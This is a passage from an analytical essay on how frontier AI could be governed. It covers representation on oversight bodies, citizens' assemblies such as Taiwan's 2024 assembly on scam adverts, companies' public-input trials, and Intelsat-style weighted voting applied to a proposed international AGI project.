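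Pielemeier found that all four groups want independent oversight and worry about the speed of AI progress, and that three call for shared standards. But the organisers worked at about the same time without coordinating, and relatively few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier sees this as a lack of coordination in the field, but it could equally be a sign that the groups want different things. An AI company employee who wants the option to slow down and a digital rights lawyer in Nairobi who wants a say in how companies assess AI could both support "independent oversight" but disagree about whom to appoint.

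The letters' signature counts also show why a body shouldn't hand out seats by counting supporters. About three-quarters of their roughly 1,800 combined signatures belong to employees of the companies the body would oversee.

### Who speaks for a constituency

Even a well-defined constituency can be hard to represent. *Pacing the Frontier* presents itself as a statement from employees, and most of its signatories are presumably ordinary staff. But they also include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. If an oversight body reserved a seat for AI workers, an executive could take it unless the rules defined "worker" more narrowly. Evaluators also have their own interests. Several signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter run evaluation organisations that would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter's request. They signed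 in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit their organisations.

Who chooses the representatives matters at least as much as how many seats there are. In July 2026, more than 30 civil society organisations and research centres complained in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026) that a new AI commission seemed to have no meaningful civil society or academic representation. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that set up the commission, had spent two decades helping to promote the idea that governments and companies should not run the internet alone. The signatories wrote that international AI processes too often invite such groups "to observe rather than participate", or to comment once others have set the priorities. GNI was among the signatories, so this is not a neutral account, but the host would not answer the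 complaint by adding a few friendly academics of its own choosing.

*Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* proposes keeping industry out of the selection of non-industry representatives. It also calls for standards bodies to publish precise definitions of each category of member, because a broad label such as "experts" can hide how many members have commercial ties. ICANN goes further and binds the representatives who administer the Empowered Community to the instructions of their own groups. Representatives then can't trade away the users' position in a private deal, but they also need permission before they can respond to a new argument. Choosing members of the public by lot would avoid self-appointed spokespeople, though people chosen that way have no constituency to report to.

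Critics of multi-stakeholder bodies add that the seats tend to go to those who can afford to attend. An AI company can pay a policy team to read every draft and fly to every meeting, while a small charity may have one person covering the whole subject. Global Network Initiative explains that MAP-AI's working groups run on volunteers who meet monthly from October 2026 to June 2027. Someone whose employer counts this as work loses little, but a freelance researcher in Lagos gives up paid hours. States have the same problem on a larger scale. Natorski notes that only a few take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI governance.

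ICANN lets people join its meetings remotely, but that doesn't guarantee they will take part. At the June 2026 forum on the bylaw change, which offered interpretation in Spanish and French, two people commented from the floor and nobody submitted a written question. The change was dull and uncontroversial, so people may have stayed quiet because they agreed with it. But taking part in ICANN's harder disputes also requires a good command of its procedures. BTW Media lists that knowledge, language skills and volunteer time among the things that determine who can use the community's powers.

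Money would help with most of this. An AI oversight body could pay public-interest members for their time, hire technical staff to work for them and translate documents early enough to be useful. The obvious funder is the AI industry, which would then be paying some of the people who are supposed to oversee it. A compulsory levy, distributed by an independent office, would at least prevent a company from cutting off funding to a member whose vote it disliked.

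## Citizens' assemblies and other ways to give the public a say

Polls are the cheapest way to find out what the public wants, and American pollsters often asked about AI in 2026. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The wording probably explains part of that range. Quinnipiac University got 77% when it offered the option of stopping or slowing down until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News and YouGov asked about a week earlier without that condition and got 55%.

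Neither question was about who should make the decision. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites two results that come closer: 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation, and 86% would support independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But an independent standard could come from a federal agency, an industry-funded body or a panel of citizens, and respondents may have had any of these in mind. Frazier doubts that polling can settle which actors should regulate AI (*Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, 2026). Most respondents have probably never had a reason to compare the options. A citizens' assembly gives a small sample of the public time to compare them before answering.

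### How an assembly works

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* cites an OECD count of almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. Taiwan held one about AI in 2024, when AI-generated scam adverts impersonating Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were costing people millions of dollars. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, describes the assembly on the website *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*.

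The organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what should be done about the adverts, and thousands of people volunteered. They then picked 447 of the volunteers by a second lottery so that the group matched the country's demographics. This corrects for traits such as age and sex, but not for other differences between people who answer a text message from the government and people who ignore it.

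Members of an assembly next hear evidence from experts and interest groups and discuss it in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the loudest people from taking over. Taiwan's members met in 44 video rooms of about ten people. AI facilitated the discussions, and a member had to persuade the rest of the room before an idea went further. Software combined the rooms' proposals the same day.

At the end, the members vote and hand their recommendations to whoever can act on them. In Taiwan, 85% backed three measures: labelling unsigned adverts as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and slowing services that did not comply. Parliament passed the resulting law with support from several parties.

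Assemblies usually seek a supermajority, which protects against an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 45% of a country would support a measure if everybody could take part. If members judge independently, a random assembly of 100 would still give the measure a simple majority about 13% of the time, but a two-thirds majority almost never. Increasing the assembly to 447 members also reduces the chance of a misleading simple majority to below 2%. Tang similarly says, in a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that samples of 1,000 and 10,000 people tend to agree on the same thing. But a community that makes up 1% of the population still has a 37% chance of having nobody in an assembly of 100.

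Taiwan's assembly had an easy subject. Hardly anyone in the country gained from the scams, the question was narrow, and the government that convened the assembly wanted to act. How fast companies should develop frontier AI is a much harder question, because the companies and governments that would have to slow down have a lot to lose.

### An assembly as a witness between rivals

Tang and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, have been proposing assemblies for AI for several years. They published *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* with Andrew Sorota in 2023. Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas later suggested replacing or supplementing OpenAI's appointed board members with an assembly drawn from around the world, according to Democracy Without Borders.

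Their most ambitious version came in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower AI development and promised outside evaluators employee-like access to the company's systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that this is not enough. They think the companies, and the US and Chinese governments, would all do better by slowing down together, but each fears slowing down alone. To overcome that fear, the parties need a way to verify each other's actions and "a witness that is credible to all parties".

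Outside evaluators could do the verifying, but a company that hires its own evaluators and writes the risk thresholds they apply will not reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

The assembly's authority would depend on people believing it. Landemore and Tang reject the idea that only coercion can end the race, so their assembly would not need the power to close a data centre. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had compared the legal force of principles from a similar global process to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke against violators. Countries and companies that refused to take part would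 risk exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips. But governments and chip suppliers would control those penalties, and an assembly could only ask for them.

Rivals might trust a citizens' assembly as a witness because neither side would have picked its members, who would own no shares in an AI company and have no career to protect in Washington or Beijing. The assembly could also set the risk thresholds, so that evaluators would no longer have to apply a company's own.

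But an assembly of 100 people drawn in proportion to world population would have about 17 members from China and four from the United States. The US government might not accept the judgements of a group with that makeup. Members living in China might not feel free to report that a Chinese company had broken a promise, and the organisers could hardly recruit there without the Chinese government's permission. The members would also depend on evaluators to tell them what was happening inside the companies, so their judgements would be no more trustworthy than the evaluators' unless the assembly could choose the evaluators, or at least dismiss them.

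Speed is another difficulty. Landemore would prefer years of in-person assemblies but fears there may not be time, so she proposes first consulting hundreds of millions of people through ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular AI services. This could produce a draft "global constitution" for AI within months, broken down by region so that disagreements stay visible. Participants in live online discussions would then revise the draft. After that, national assemblies and a final global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could ratify, amend or replace it.

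In the fast stage, the companies' own models would collect and summarise the public's views, which is hard to reconcile with the independence that Landemore and Tang asked for in September. Landemore acknowledges part of the problem and cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey. The values expressed by the models were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed, and sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society. Using several companies' models would expose some of the distortions, but all of those companies have an interest in how the public answers a question about slowing them down.

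### What AI companies have tried

AI companies have already asked the public to help write their models' rules of conduct. The best-documented trial is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. When Anthropic trains a Claude model on its constitution, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers based on the constitution's principles, then learns from an AI's judgments about which of two answers fits them better.

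For the trial, about 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the adult population, wrote principles on Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups voters with similar opinions. The researchers kept statements that had support across the groups, removed duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as instructions for a model. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

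The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and were about equally helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including age, disability and race. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer.

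Landemore takes the result as evidence that public input can make a model better. The result does show that a developer can train a model on principles written by the public without making it less capable. The lower bias is weaker evidence for involving the public, because it may come from the emphasis on impartiality, which Anthropic's staff could have added themselves. The trial also compared only two constitutions, and a different group of a thousand Americans might have produced a different result.

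Anthropic adopted little from the trial. In 2024 it added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3. Landemore notes that a small internal team wrote the new constitution, published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts. Anthropic had meanwhile used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to do with it. This was market research and gave users no say over the new constitution.

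OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams in 2023, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting the public's views on AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could have supported. OpenAI continued on a smaller scale. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how OpenAI's models should behave. The respondents' answers largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models, and OpenAI changed some of the rules where they didn't. The respondents had more influence than the participants in Anthropic's trial, although OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on.

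Meta ran the largest discussions. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to bring together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, who discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. Two more forums on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each had over 1,000 participants, who discussed topics including what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data. Landemore wants Meta to turn these one-off pilots into a permanent institution. The forums do not seem to have opened up Meta's own rule-making much. In September 2025, after press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines, the Stanford lab's associate director, Siu (2025), complained in *Let the Public Govern AI* that a small group of the same people often makes such rules behind closed doors.

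*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes processes commissioned by companies among the ways to make AI more democratic, and proposes "Democracy Levels" as milestones. The company trials have made little progress. In each one, the company chose the subject, usually how a product should behave, and was free to ignore the answer. None of these companies asked the public whether to train a more capable model, use it internally or release it.

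Public bodies in the United States have started to hold their own consultations. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels and Engaged California, a state programme that has asked residents how AI is affecting their work. These could influence how a state regulates employers or uses AI, but they have little influence over frontier development. Internationally, the campaign Citizens' Track on AI published a white paper in July 2026 and then recommended ways to include public deliberation in the next UN dialogue on AI governance.

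### What assemblies have changed outside AI

Landemore cites Ireland and France as proof that national assemblies work. Ireland has the better record. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended legalising same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. Another assembly of 99 citizens and a chair studied abortion over five weekends and recommended ending the near-total ban. Voters chose to end it in 2018, by 66% to 34%.

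Ireland can change its constitution only by referendum, and the assemblies helped its politicians find out what voters would accept once they had heard the arguments. The referendums then gave the recommendations legal force. This process does not always work. In March 2024 voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of an assembly on gender equality, after the government, rather than the assembly, had written the wording.

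If an assembly's proposals don't go to a referendum, the government can reject some of them, as France's climate convention shows. Its 150 members met for seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020 and produced 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but rejected three almost at once, including a tax on dividends.

How many of the other proposals became law depends on how far a proposal can be weakened and still count. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for choosing decision-makers by lot, says that France has implemented more than 60% of the proposals. But members of the convention had wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government's law reduced this to two and a half hours, and the ban covered only three routes. An advocate of assemblies might count that as a success, but in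 February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10.

The nearest precedent for Landemore and Tang's proposal is the Global Assembly of 2021. The organisers drew 100 locations by lot, weighted by population, and local groups recruited candidates near each one. The 100 people chosen from these candidates met online with interpreters and wrote a declaration on the climate crisis for the UN summit in Glasgow. So ordinary people from very different countries can discuss a difficult subject and agree on a text. But the governments in Glasgow had not promised to respond to the declaration, and it had no visible effect on their negotiations.

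Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reported that organisers launched a permanent successor in September 2024, with the backing of some governments, and chose climate as its first subject. That backing may make the assembly more likely to be heard. An AI assembly would need the same backing from the United States and China, the governments it is supposed to be independent of.

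### Who sets the question, and who has to listen

Organisers who cannot choose an assembly's members can still choose its question, briefing papers and speakers. For example, an assembly asked to recommend safeguards for the next generation of models may never get to discuss whether companies should build them. A related worry is that AI companies fund research on assemblies and deliberation, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes.

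Members can take back some control by asking for speakers themselves. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post for people in the AI safety movement, predicts that some governments, such as France's, will resist inviting speakers who are worried about AI safety but will object less if participants request them. The post also encourages campaigners to reach future participants in advance through YouTubers, podcasts and documentaries. It insists on transparency, but AI companies could run the same kind of campaign with far more money. A larger group could also set the agenda. According to PDIS, Taiwan's digital innovation office, 1,000 American survey participants did this for an online forum in an earlier trial with OpenAI.

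Critics also doubt that randomly chosen people can understand frontier AI well enough to govern it. The strength of this objection depends on what an assembly is asked to do. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, but not to diagnosing an urgent technical problem. An assembly could not have worked out in December 2026 how serious the newly found cryptographic weaknesses were, but it could have decided a year earlier how long a company may keep such a discovery secret and which foreign governments the company must tell. Afterwards, it could have reviewed whether companies followed those rules.

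Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes to deal with the technical difficulty by giving members more training and less to write. After a three-month briefing on AI, a council of 100 representative Americans would serve for two years and select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Members could learn a lot in that time, but the proposal makes the problem of agenda control worse, because AI companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions and experts from government and industry would compile the training materials.

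The hardest objection to answer is that assemblies can't enforce their recommendations, and most of the record outside Ireland supports it. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes a warning, based on experience in the United States and Singapore, that without institutional commitment online participation can produce much engagement but little real influence. An assembly also disbands after its report, while the company it advised carries on. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues for paying more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or political party can still press a company or government a year after the report came out.

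Giving an assembly binding power would solve this but reduce accountability, since nobody can vote out people chosen by lot. As a middle course, a company or oversight body could commit before the lottery to follow any recommendation with two-thirds support unless it publishes its reasons for refusing, much as ICANN's board has to explain itself when it acts against the advice of governments. The assembly could also have the right to meet again after a year and vote on whether the reasons were good enough.

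## How votes are weighted in a jointly owned project

States that pay for a project together usually prefer weighted voting to the one vote per member of a citizens' assembly, because those that pay the most expect the most say. Weighted voting gives members votes in proportion to a measure such as investment, population or use. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, used this system for decades, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes similar rules for building AGI. The United States had a majority of the votes in Intelsat's early years and would have one in the proposed AGI project, so whether the other members have any control depends on the rules for important decisions.

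### Intelsat's American majority

The US government chose a joint satellite system largely for political reasons. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the idea to April 1961, when President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race, just after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space. Vice President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global satellite system. The system would also reach developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T was unlikely to serve if it built its own network. In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up the system with other countries. The president appointed three of its 15 board members.

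American negotiators kept the talks on a global commercial communications satellite system out of the United Nations, where they expected developing countries to demand one vote per state. They dealt mainly with the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to them. The governments opened an interim agreement for signature on 20 August 1964. The full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

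Each member had a quota, which fixed its share of the costs, the ownership and the votes. The negotiators based the first quotas on estimates of telephone traffic, including domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because it had Hawaii and Guam. The United States received 61.0%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, probably because two digits were transposed.) The estimated cost was $200 million, of which the United States owed $122 million and Britain $16.8 million.

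The larger members, and smaller ones that pooled their quotas, ran the system through a committee. The committee had to try to act unanimously, but if it could not, it decided by a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could outvote everyone else combined on most questions. However, the United States could not hold a valid meeting unless other members with at least 8.5 votes in total attended. And 14 kinds of decision needed the support of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 12.5. These included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and COMSAT's pay for managing the system.

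The United States had 61 votes and needed 12.5 more to reach the 73.5 required for those decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5, so it also needed some European support. Britain and France would have been enough, with 14.5 votes between them. To block a decision, opponents needed more than 26.5 of the 39 votes outside the United States. The Europeans had 30.5, so they could block one if nearly all of them voted together. But after 60 days of deadlock on the design, budget, contracts or launches of the first satellites, the United States needed only 8.5 extra votes, which it could get from Canada, Australia and Japan alone.

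New members diluted existing members' quotas in proportion, but the negotiators had capped the newcomers' combined share at 17%, so they could reduce the American share from 61% to no less than about 50.6% (61 × 0.83).

According to Forethought, members took most decisions unanimously. The United States may have accommodated its partners, or the partners may have given in because they knew they would lose a vote. COMSAT, which represented the United States on the committee, also had a lot of influence before any vote. It managed the system, so it drafted the budgets and assessed the bids that the committee considered. The partners could get information too, by inspecting the accounts for joint spending and nominating technicians to help assess satellite designs.

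### Renegotiation, competition and privatisation

The Europeans accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and because the agreement promised a renegotiation. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink. The target date for permanent arrangements was 1 January 1970, but they took effect only on 12 February 1973, after three conferences. The delay suited the United States, since the interim agreement stayed in force until its replacement was ready. The replacement, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), also needed the consent of states with two thirds of the old quotas, so it could not take effect without the United States, which nevertheless gave up its majority.

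From 1973, each member's share of the investment depended on its share of the use. Votes on the new board of governors also depended on use, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. Any excess was split equally among the other governors. For example, if one governor was due half the votes and there were 20 others, each of the 20 would gain half a percentage point, which mattered much more to the smallest than to the largest.

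The board still had to seek unanimity first. If that failed, a substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority, but it needed three other governors to join it to block a decision under the second rule.

All the member states also met in an assembly with one vote each, so India's vote counted the same as Monaco's. The assembly could make recommendations on general policy, approve amendments and expel a state that broke the agreement, while the board ran the business. After the assembly approved an amendment, it still had to be ratified, either by two thirds of the states if they together held two thirds of the investment, or by 85% of the states regardless of investment. A large investor could therefore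 make the treaty harder to amend, but could not block a change that nearly all the other states wanted.

The American share kept falling as other countries used the system more. By 1996 it was 19%, still the largest among the 139 members, according to *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. At that level the United States could no longer block a two-thirds vote alone. Intelsat had also lost its near-monopoly. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with it in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s.

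Intelsat typically operated by consensus, and some of its owners told GAO that its lengthy decision-making did not suit a changing market. GAO reported that Intelsat's decision makers later concluded that privatisation would speed up business decisions. Many developing countries resisted change because they feared losing affordable telephone service. A US Senate report argued that no company in a mature market should have the privileges of an intergovernmental body. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened Intelsat with sanctions if it did not privatise on acceptable terms. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a private company, according to *Tax Policy*, a report on its tax treatment.

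Other rich countries had also stopped supporting the old structure, so the law was not the only cause. Still, the United States had much more power over Intelsat in 2000 than its votes alone gave it, because it controlled access to a large market.

| Period | US share of votes | How the governing body decided if it could not agree unanimously |
|---|---|---|
| Interim agreement, from 1964 | 61.0% at first; about 50.6% if new members took their full 17% | Majority of votes cast; on 14 matters, 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's, or 8.5 on some of them after 60 days |
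| Permanent agreement, from 1973 | At most 40%; investment share down to 19% by 1996 | Four governors with two thirds of the votes, or all but three governors |
| Private company, from July 2001 | No votes by treaty | Company management and shareholders |

### An AGI project on the same model

Forethought presents its proposal for an AGI project as a work in progress. Its author does not plan to develop it further and has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. But it describes the voting in enough detail for others to check, which most proposals of this size do not.

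The project would have nine founding states. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the production of advanced chips. Taiwan is even more important but would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Both Taiwan and China could become ordinary members.

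Votes in the project would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would own 15% together, or a little under 2% each if they split it equally. Countries in good standing would receive 10%, half of it divided equally between countries and half by population. To be in good standing, a country must not attack members or train very large models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other states, companies and individuals, to pay for successive training runs.

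Nigeria would get roughly 0.17% of the votes from the reserved 10%, about one three-hundredth of the American share. Forethought acknowledges that this arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population, but doubts that the United States would accept less influence.

The United States would have at least 52% of the votes, so it could make most decisions alone, as these would need only a simple majority. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States would therefore need the agreement of five of the other eight founders, and any four of them could block it. The other members could not pass a major decision without the United States.

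The Five Eyes countries alone would be one founder short of six. If they voted together, the four chip-producing states could block every major decision, and so could the four Five Eyes countries other than the United States.

The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, gives a rough idea of how this divides influence. If members join a proposal one at a time in random order, a member's power is the share of orders in which it turns the proposal from losing to winning. On ordinary decisions the United States always does this, so it has 100% of the power. On major decisions, suppose the United States can easily reach two thirds of the votes, so only the founders' test matters. It is then decisive whenever it joins sixth or later, which is four of the nine possible positions, so its power is 4/9, or 44%. Each of the other eight founders has (5/9)/8, or about 7%.

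The founders' test would also be fairly good at catching honest mistakes. If each founder is as likely to approve as each party in the earlier three-party example (0.2 for a harmful release, 0.9 for a needed safety measure), the harmful release passes about 0.2% of the time and the needed measure about 90%. Almost all the failures to adopt a needed measure come from American refusals, because at least five of the other eight founders would approve it 99.5% of the time. The 0.2% is far too low, though, because allies that rely on the same contractor's tests would miss some of the same problems.

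### Which shares count

The two-thirds test might not constrain the United States, because shares that companies buy carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then pass the two-thirds test alone, and the founders' test would be the only remaining limit on it.

More generally, let V be the percentage of the equity that carries votes. The United States reaches two thirds alone if

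52 / V ≥ 2/3

which is true whenever V is 78 or less. States would have to buy more than one of the 23 percentage points to bring the United States below two thirds. And since the project would sell these shares in stages, the United States would start with 67.5% of the votes, before anyone had bought any.

The American share of the votes could be higher still, because countries in good standing might get no votes for their 10%. The draft treaty in the appendix to Forethought's proposal lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members, and many of these countries would not be members. Nearly all of them would also have no seat on the board, which is limited to countries with more than 1% of the investment. If their 10% carried no votes, the founders would have all the votes at the start, and the United States would have 52 of 67.

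| Who buys the 23%, and who votes | Percentage of equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| States buy all of it | 100 | 52.0% |
| States buy half and companies half | 88.5 | 58.8% |
| Companies buy all of it | 77 | 67.5% |
| Companies buy all of it, and the 10% for countries in good standing carries no votes | 67 | 77.6% |

The result reverses if the project measures two thirds against all the equity, including shares without votes. In the last row of the table, the founders together hold 67% of the equity and would need 66.7% to pass a major decision, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point could block it. The draft treaty does not define what the two thirds is measured against, so the same shareholdings could give the United States two thirds of the votes or give nearly every ally a veto.

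The draft treaty also requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions, while the main text requires the agreement of two thirds of the founders as well. This may be an oversight, since the main text describes the rules for major decisions as meaningful constraints on American power. But under the draft, a United States with 67.5% of the votes could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty to change these rules.

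Intelsat's 1964 rule avoided this weakness by requiring a fixed number of votes beyond the largest member's, so the United States needed partners however many votes it had. At the start, it needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 votes, or 32%. The AGI project's founders' test would be stricter than Intelsat's rule if the treaty included it, because it would require the support of five of the eight other founders, or 63%.

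A simple fix would be to put the founders' test into the treaty and require the same test for changing it. The project could also accept private investment without giving the United States a larger share of the votes. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, a different proposal, partly separates investment from voting power with share classes that all earn profits but carry different numbers of votes.

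### What counts as a major decision

The founders' test protects the other members only on decisions that count as major. In the draft treaty, these include choosing the company that develops the AI, setting constraints on the model's rules of conduct, deploying a model, releasing its weights, and amending or enforcing the treaty. One example of a constraint is that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. Voting on such constraints would give the allies a say over the secret and open loyalties that make AI-enabled coups possible.

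Starting a training run is not on the list, so the United States could decide alone when to train and how fast to go, as long as development followed a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. It could apparently also decide alone whether a member may train a very large model outside the project, since that permission is not on the list either, and could use this power to exempt an American company. It is unclear whether the list covers internal use, because "when to deploy a model" could mean releasing it to customers or using it inside the project.

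The draft has no rule for settling disputes about whether a decision is major. If settling them counts as an ordinary decision, the United States would do it alone. Intelsat had a better procedure after 1973. The board's chairman ruled on whether a question was substantive or procedural, and two thirds of the governors voting, with one vote each, could overrule the chairman. An AGI project could do the same, or treat any question as major if three founders asked.

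Because enforcement is a major decision, the United States could veto action against itself. In Intelsat's assembly, by contrast, two thirds of the states voting could expel any member after 1973, whatever its investment. Expelling the United States, the largest investor, would have been self-destructive, but the country had no formal power to veto its own expulsion.

Intelsat's 60-day rule, which lowered the voting threshold after a deadlock, would be dangerous to copy for decisions about releasing a model. It could help members adopt an overdue repair, but a member that wanted an early release could wait for the threshold to fall. A bad decision about satellites would probably have led, at worst, to an expensive network that worked poorly, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

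### Equal votes and consensus

One vote per state would remove the American majority, and consensus would give every state a veto. The table compares these rules for the nine founders. Its second row assumes that the United States and its partners also have two thirds of the votes.

| Rule | Smallest group that can decide | Smallest group that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes, simple majority | The United States | The United States |
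| Two thirds of the votes and six founders | The United States and five others | The United States, or any four others |
| One vote per state, simple majority | Any five | Any five |
| One vote per state, two thirds | Any six | Any four |
| Consensus | All nine | Any one |

Equal votes would let six allies deploy a model over American objections, although the United States had paid for more than half of it. No American government is likely to accept that, and in the 1960s the prospect of equal votes kept the Intelsat talks out of the United Nations. In a worldwide body, equal votes would also give a microstate of a few thousand people as much influence as India, which has more than a billion.

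Equal votes can also hide a dominant member. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat. Its agreement (Gesetzblatt der DDR, East Germany's official gazette, 1972) required the board to seek unanimity and otherwise let it decide by two thirds of all its members, even though members paid different contributions. The Soviet Union had no formal majority, but most of the other early members were its allies, and the voting rule does not show whether they could refuse it anything.

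Consensus gives small members the most protection but makes it hardest to act. If each of nine founders independently has a 0.9 probability of approving a needed safety measure, all nine approve it only 39% of the time. Intelsat could work by consensus for so long partly because it could fall back on a vote, so a member holding out alone knew that the others could go ahead anyway.

The voting compromise on Intelsat's board after 1973 would suit an AGI project, with some changes. It capped the largest member's votes, but also allowed a decision to pass if all but three governors supported it. This kept the United States powerful but unable to block decisions that nearly all the other governors wanted. On a board of 20 or more governors, "all but three" was close to unanimity. Among nine founders it would mean only six, so six allies could overrule the United States. "All but one" would be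 closer to the original, and the United States might accept it for decisions to pause or shut down a system, where delay is most dangerous.

### Whether a majority member shares control

The United States would share control of the AGI project's major decisions if the treaty included the founders' test, and would keep sole control of the rest.

That may still be a good deal for the allies. Forethought argues that the most likely alternative to an international project is American domination of AI, through private companies or a national project. Allies with a vote on deployment would have more influence than they had over the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026. They would also get information, as Intelsat's smaller members found, and governments that know what an unreleased model can do can at least prepare for it.

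The deal looks worse if the main danger is that an American president misuses the project. The president's administration would cast all of the American votes, so the president could control every ordinary decision. To pass a major decision, the president would need the agreement of five allied governments, several of which depend on the United States for their defence. The president could pressure each ally separately, and the decision would still pass if three refused. The founders' test would be a real obstacle, but a weaker one than you would expect from the number of countries.

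The allies should also be wary of the promise to renegotiate. Like Intelsat's first agreement, the draft treaty is interim, and its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's members could expect better terms later because the American lead was shrinking. AGI could instead widen the American lead, as Forethought recognises, leaving the United States with less reason to give up its majority just as the talks began.

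The members could instead agree at the outset to reduce the American share on fixed dates. They could tie each member's votes to how much it uses the AI, as Intelsat did with its satellites, but the American share would probably not fall for a long time because the United States would be one of the heaviest users. Members would also gain votes by using AI more, even where caution would be wiser. Fixed dates seem better, provided the United States could not cancel the reductions with its own votes.

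Finally, a veto must be enforceable against a government that ignores it, and half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought therefore proposes dividing the encrypted model weights among the founders and giving the leaders of each founding state access to kill switches for the data centres.

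## One joint project or several separate ones

A country that lost a vote in Intelsat could launch satellites of its own, and several did. Members of Forethought's AGI project would not have that option, because they would have to stop training frontier models outside it. The alternative is to keep several developers and rely on them to check one another. Each would have less power than a single joint project, but would be under pressure to stay ahead of its competitors.

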